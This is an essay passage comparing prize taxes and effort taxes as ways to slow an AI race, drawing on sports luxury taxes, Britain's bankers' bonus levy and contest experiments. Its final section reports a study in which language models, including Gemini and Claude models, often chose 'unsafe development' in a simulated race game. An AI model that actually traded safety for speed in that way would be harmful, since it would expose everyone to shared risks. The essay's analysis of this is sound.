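The Dodgers' tax came to over 40 cents for every dollar of payroll, which shows that a heavy effort tax needn't stop a rich contestant from setting records. Still, the Dodgers might have spent even more without the tax. In the basic model, a 40 percent tax on all effort reduces effort by 29 percent, and a growing prize could easily hide a fall of that size.

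Most statistical studies of luxury taxes measure how evenly clubs share wins, not how much they spend in total. In *Market Size Disparity Moderates Competitive Balance Interventions in US Sports Leagues*, Davis, Ransom and colleagues (2026) compare four leagues from 1967 to 2023. They associate luxury taxes with a less even spread of wins in leagues whose markets differ greatly in size, and find no significant effect in baseball. But when they assigned the policies to random dates as a check, the apparent influence of market size on the luxury tax's effect was no stronger than chance could produce.

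How a league uses the revenue from a payroll tax may matter as much as the tax rate. In *The Effect of Luxury Taxes on Competitive Balance*, Dietl, Lang and Werner (2008) model a tax on clubs with above-average payrolls, with the revenue going to clubs below the average. They conclude that the tax raises total salaries because the poorer clubs add more to their payrolls than the richer ones cut.

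But this conclusion doesn't follow from the subsidy they define. Under their formula, a poor club receives a fraction of the gap between its payroll and the average, so it loses some of the subsidy when it spends more. They solve the model as if spending more increased the subsidy. Under the formula as stated, total salaries would fall.

For the developers who would earn 120 and 60, total effort rises from 40 to 43.6 if the leader pays a 25 percent tax on its effort and the follower gets a 25 percent subsidy on its own. If the leader instead pays the follower a quarter of the difference between their spending, total effort falls to 32, because the follower also receives less the more it spends. Research grants for weaker laboratories would resemble the first scheme. Baseball uses neither scheme; according to MLB Trade Rumors, the first $3.5 million of its tax revenue goes to player benefits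 and half of the rest to players' retirement accounts.

Dietl and colleagues also describe a 1997 model by Daniel Marburger in which the supply of players is fixed and clubs get none of the tax back. Salaries then fall by the amount of the tax, so the clubs' profits don't change and the players bear the whole tax, as chip makers would if their factories were full.

The comparison between sports leagues and the AI race is limited. Clubs compete every year, so a losing club can try again and the league can correct a badly chosen tax rate. AI developers may compete only once for the largest prize, which leaves less chance to learn and more reason to spend everything at once. One club's payroll also doesn't endanger the other clubs, so sports leagues provide evidence about spending but not about dangers shared by all competitors.

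### Britain's tax on bankers' bonuses

Banking is closer to AI in this respect, because one bank's failure can bring down others. Many politicians blamed bankers' bonuses for the risk-taking behind the financial crisis, and in December 2009 the British government introduced a tax on them. *The Effects of the Bonus Tax* (Radulescu, 2010) describes it as a one-off levy of 50 percent on discretionary bonuses above £25,000 that banks awarded between December 9, 2009 and April 5, 2010. The tax on a bonus of £225,000, for example, was £100,000.

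A bonus is a prize for an individual banker, so the levy resembled a prize tax. *The taxation of bonuses and its effect on executive compensation and risk-taking* (von Ehrlich and Radulescu, 2017) used data on about 11,000 executive directors to compare those at banks that had to pay the tax with similar directors elsewhere, before and after it began. Cash bonuses after tax fell by about 40 percent, but the banks made up the difference with shares, share options and long-term incentive plans. Total pay didn't change, and neither did the banks' risk. The banks bore the cost of the tax, and the study also found signs that they paid lower dividends as a result.

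The banks could move the prize out of the taxed part, which weakened the tax more than an untaxable advantage of fixed size would have. The winner of an AI race might do something similar by keeping its prices low to gain market share, so that it reported little profit while its power grew.

The levy was a poor test of a prize tax in one respect, though, because it came too late to change behaviour. The government announced it near the end of 2009, and it ended four months later. Bankers had already taken the risks that earned their 2009 bonuses, and they had little reason to expect a tax on their 2010 bonuses. Even if the levy had covered shares and options, it might not have changed how much risk they took.

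A permanent bonus tax could have increased risk-taking. Grossmann, Lang and Dietl (2016), in *Why Taxing Executives' Bonuses Can Foster Risk-Taking Behavior*, model an employer that responds to the tax by raising the manager's fixed salary and lowering the bonus rate. The manager then makes less effort and takes more risk. This result depends on an employer rewriting a contract, so it applies more directly to an AI company's staff than to the company itself. But a government that taxed a developer's winnings would also have to consider how the developer then paid the people who decide when a model is safe to release.

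The European levy on bank borrowing discussed earlier was the matching tax on an input. As with the bonus tax, banks moved towards what the levy didn't cover, in this case riskier assets. The comparison can't show which kind of tax works better, because the borrowing levies recurred every year while the bonus tax lasted four months.

A large bank can also expect the state to rescue it after a disaster, but no state could rescue an AI developer from a global catastrophe. Von Ehrlich and Radulescu note that shareholders in a bank that is too big to fail gain from risk, because the state will cover part of the losses.

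### Volunteers in the laboratory

Experiments allow a cleaner test because the researcher sets both the prize and the cost of effort. The main finding is that people spend more than the equilibrium predicts. In *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (2013), the economist Roman Sheremeta surveyed 30 such experiments and found that volunteers typically overspent by 72 percent.

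One explanation is that they enjoy winning. Sheremeta tested this in an earlier paper, *Experimental Comparison of Multi-Stage and One-Stage Contests* (2010), by letting volunteers bid for a prize they knew was worth nothing. About four in ten still paid to compete for it. A 100 percent prize tax would also leave contestants with a prize worth nothing.

If enjoyment explains all the overspending, the two taxes no longer have equal effects. The three developers in the running example would then spend 103 in total instead of 60, as if the prize were worth 155 instead of 90. A 50 percent prize tax would take 45 of the prize money but leave the enjoyment untaxed, so total effort would fall by 29 percent, to 73. A 100 percent effort tax would still cut total effort by half, from 103 to about 52. Some of the overspending is probably due to mistakes, however, and the calculation doesn't apply to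 that part.

It is also unclear whether the pleasure of winning grows with the stakes. A student who bids a dollar when there is no prize may enjoy the game, but a company wouldn't spend billions for the same feeling. Its founders, however, may value being first far more than the student values winning.

People seem to compete less hard when the prize is divided. In *Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (2020), Timothy Cason, William Masters and Sheremeta compared a lottery for the whole prize with a contest that divided it in proportion to each player's effort. The theory predicts the same effort in both, but volunteers made more effort in the lottery, and their payoffs were more unequal. Paying the losers a fixed share is a different rule, which should reduce effort even in theory. The experiment suggests that rules dividing the AI market among several developers might slow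 them more than the formulas imply.

### People and language models in an AI race

Two recent studies use a game designed to model AI development. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and had each choose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, and the unsafe choice also paid more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player who had gone further won a prize of 100. A winner who had played unsafe risked losing all their own earnings. This risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds they had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

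How safely people played did not differ significantly between a maximum of 60 percent and one of 90, although the researchers had expected safer play at 90. A player's general attitude to risk didn't predict unsafe choices either. The rival's behaviour mattered more. When a player had just played safe and the two were level, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80 percent higher if the rival had just played unsafe. Players were also less likely to choose unsafe when they were ahead, although this result was weaker.

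Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their planned tests had failed, and they don't treat them as proof of cause and effect. They attribute the second pattern to a fear of falling behind. The rules also made unsafe play a low-risk way to catch up, because a player that lost kept its earnings from the rounds however recklessly it had played. A losing AI developer would have no such protection in a catastrophe that harmed everyone.

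*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven language models with the human volunteers in the same game. The people chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time in the first five rounds. OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano did so 17 percent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so 33 percent of the time, and three of Google's Gemini models did so between 73 and 83 percent of the time. Unlike the people, Claude Opus 5 reacted sharply to the private risk, choosing unsafe development almost always when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high.

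These figures are poor evidence of how AI companies would behave, because the models' choices depended heavily on their instructions. Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very unwilling, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the main comparison, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent.

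Neither study tested a prize tax or an effort tax. The prize was 100 in every game, and the only drawback of speed for the players was private risk. We can still use the payoffs to estimate roughly what a smaller prize would have changed. If the game lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90 percent and the rival always plays safe, a player who also always plays safe ties and earns 59. With a single unsafe round, the player runs a 10 percent risk of losing everything but otherwise wins outright, which raises expected earnings to about 99.

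If the prize were 50, the same choice would raise expected earnings from 34 to 54. The temptation is half as large but still strong, because even the smallest lead wins the prize, as in an all-pay auction. Even with no prize, one unsafe round would pay slightly more than playing safe throughout. A fine for each unsafe round could stop the player if someone could detect those rounds. The fine would have to exceed 40 with the full prize, but only about 20 with half of it.
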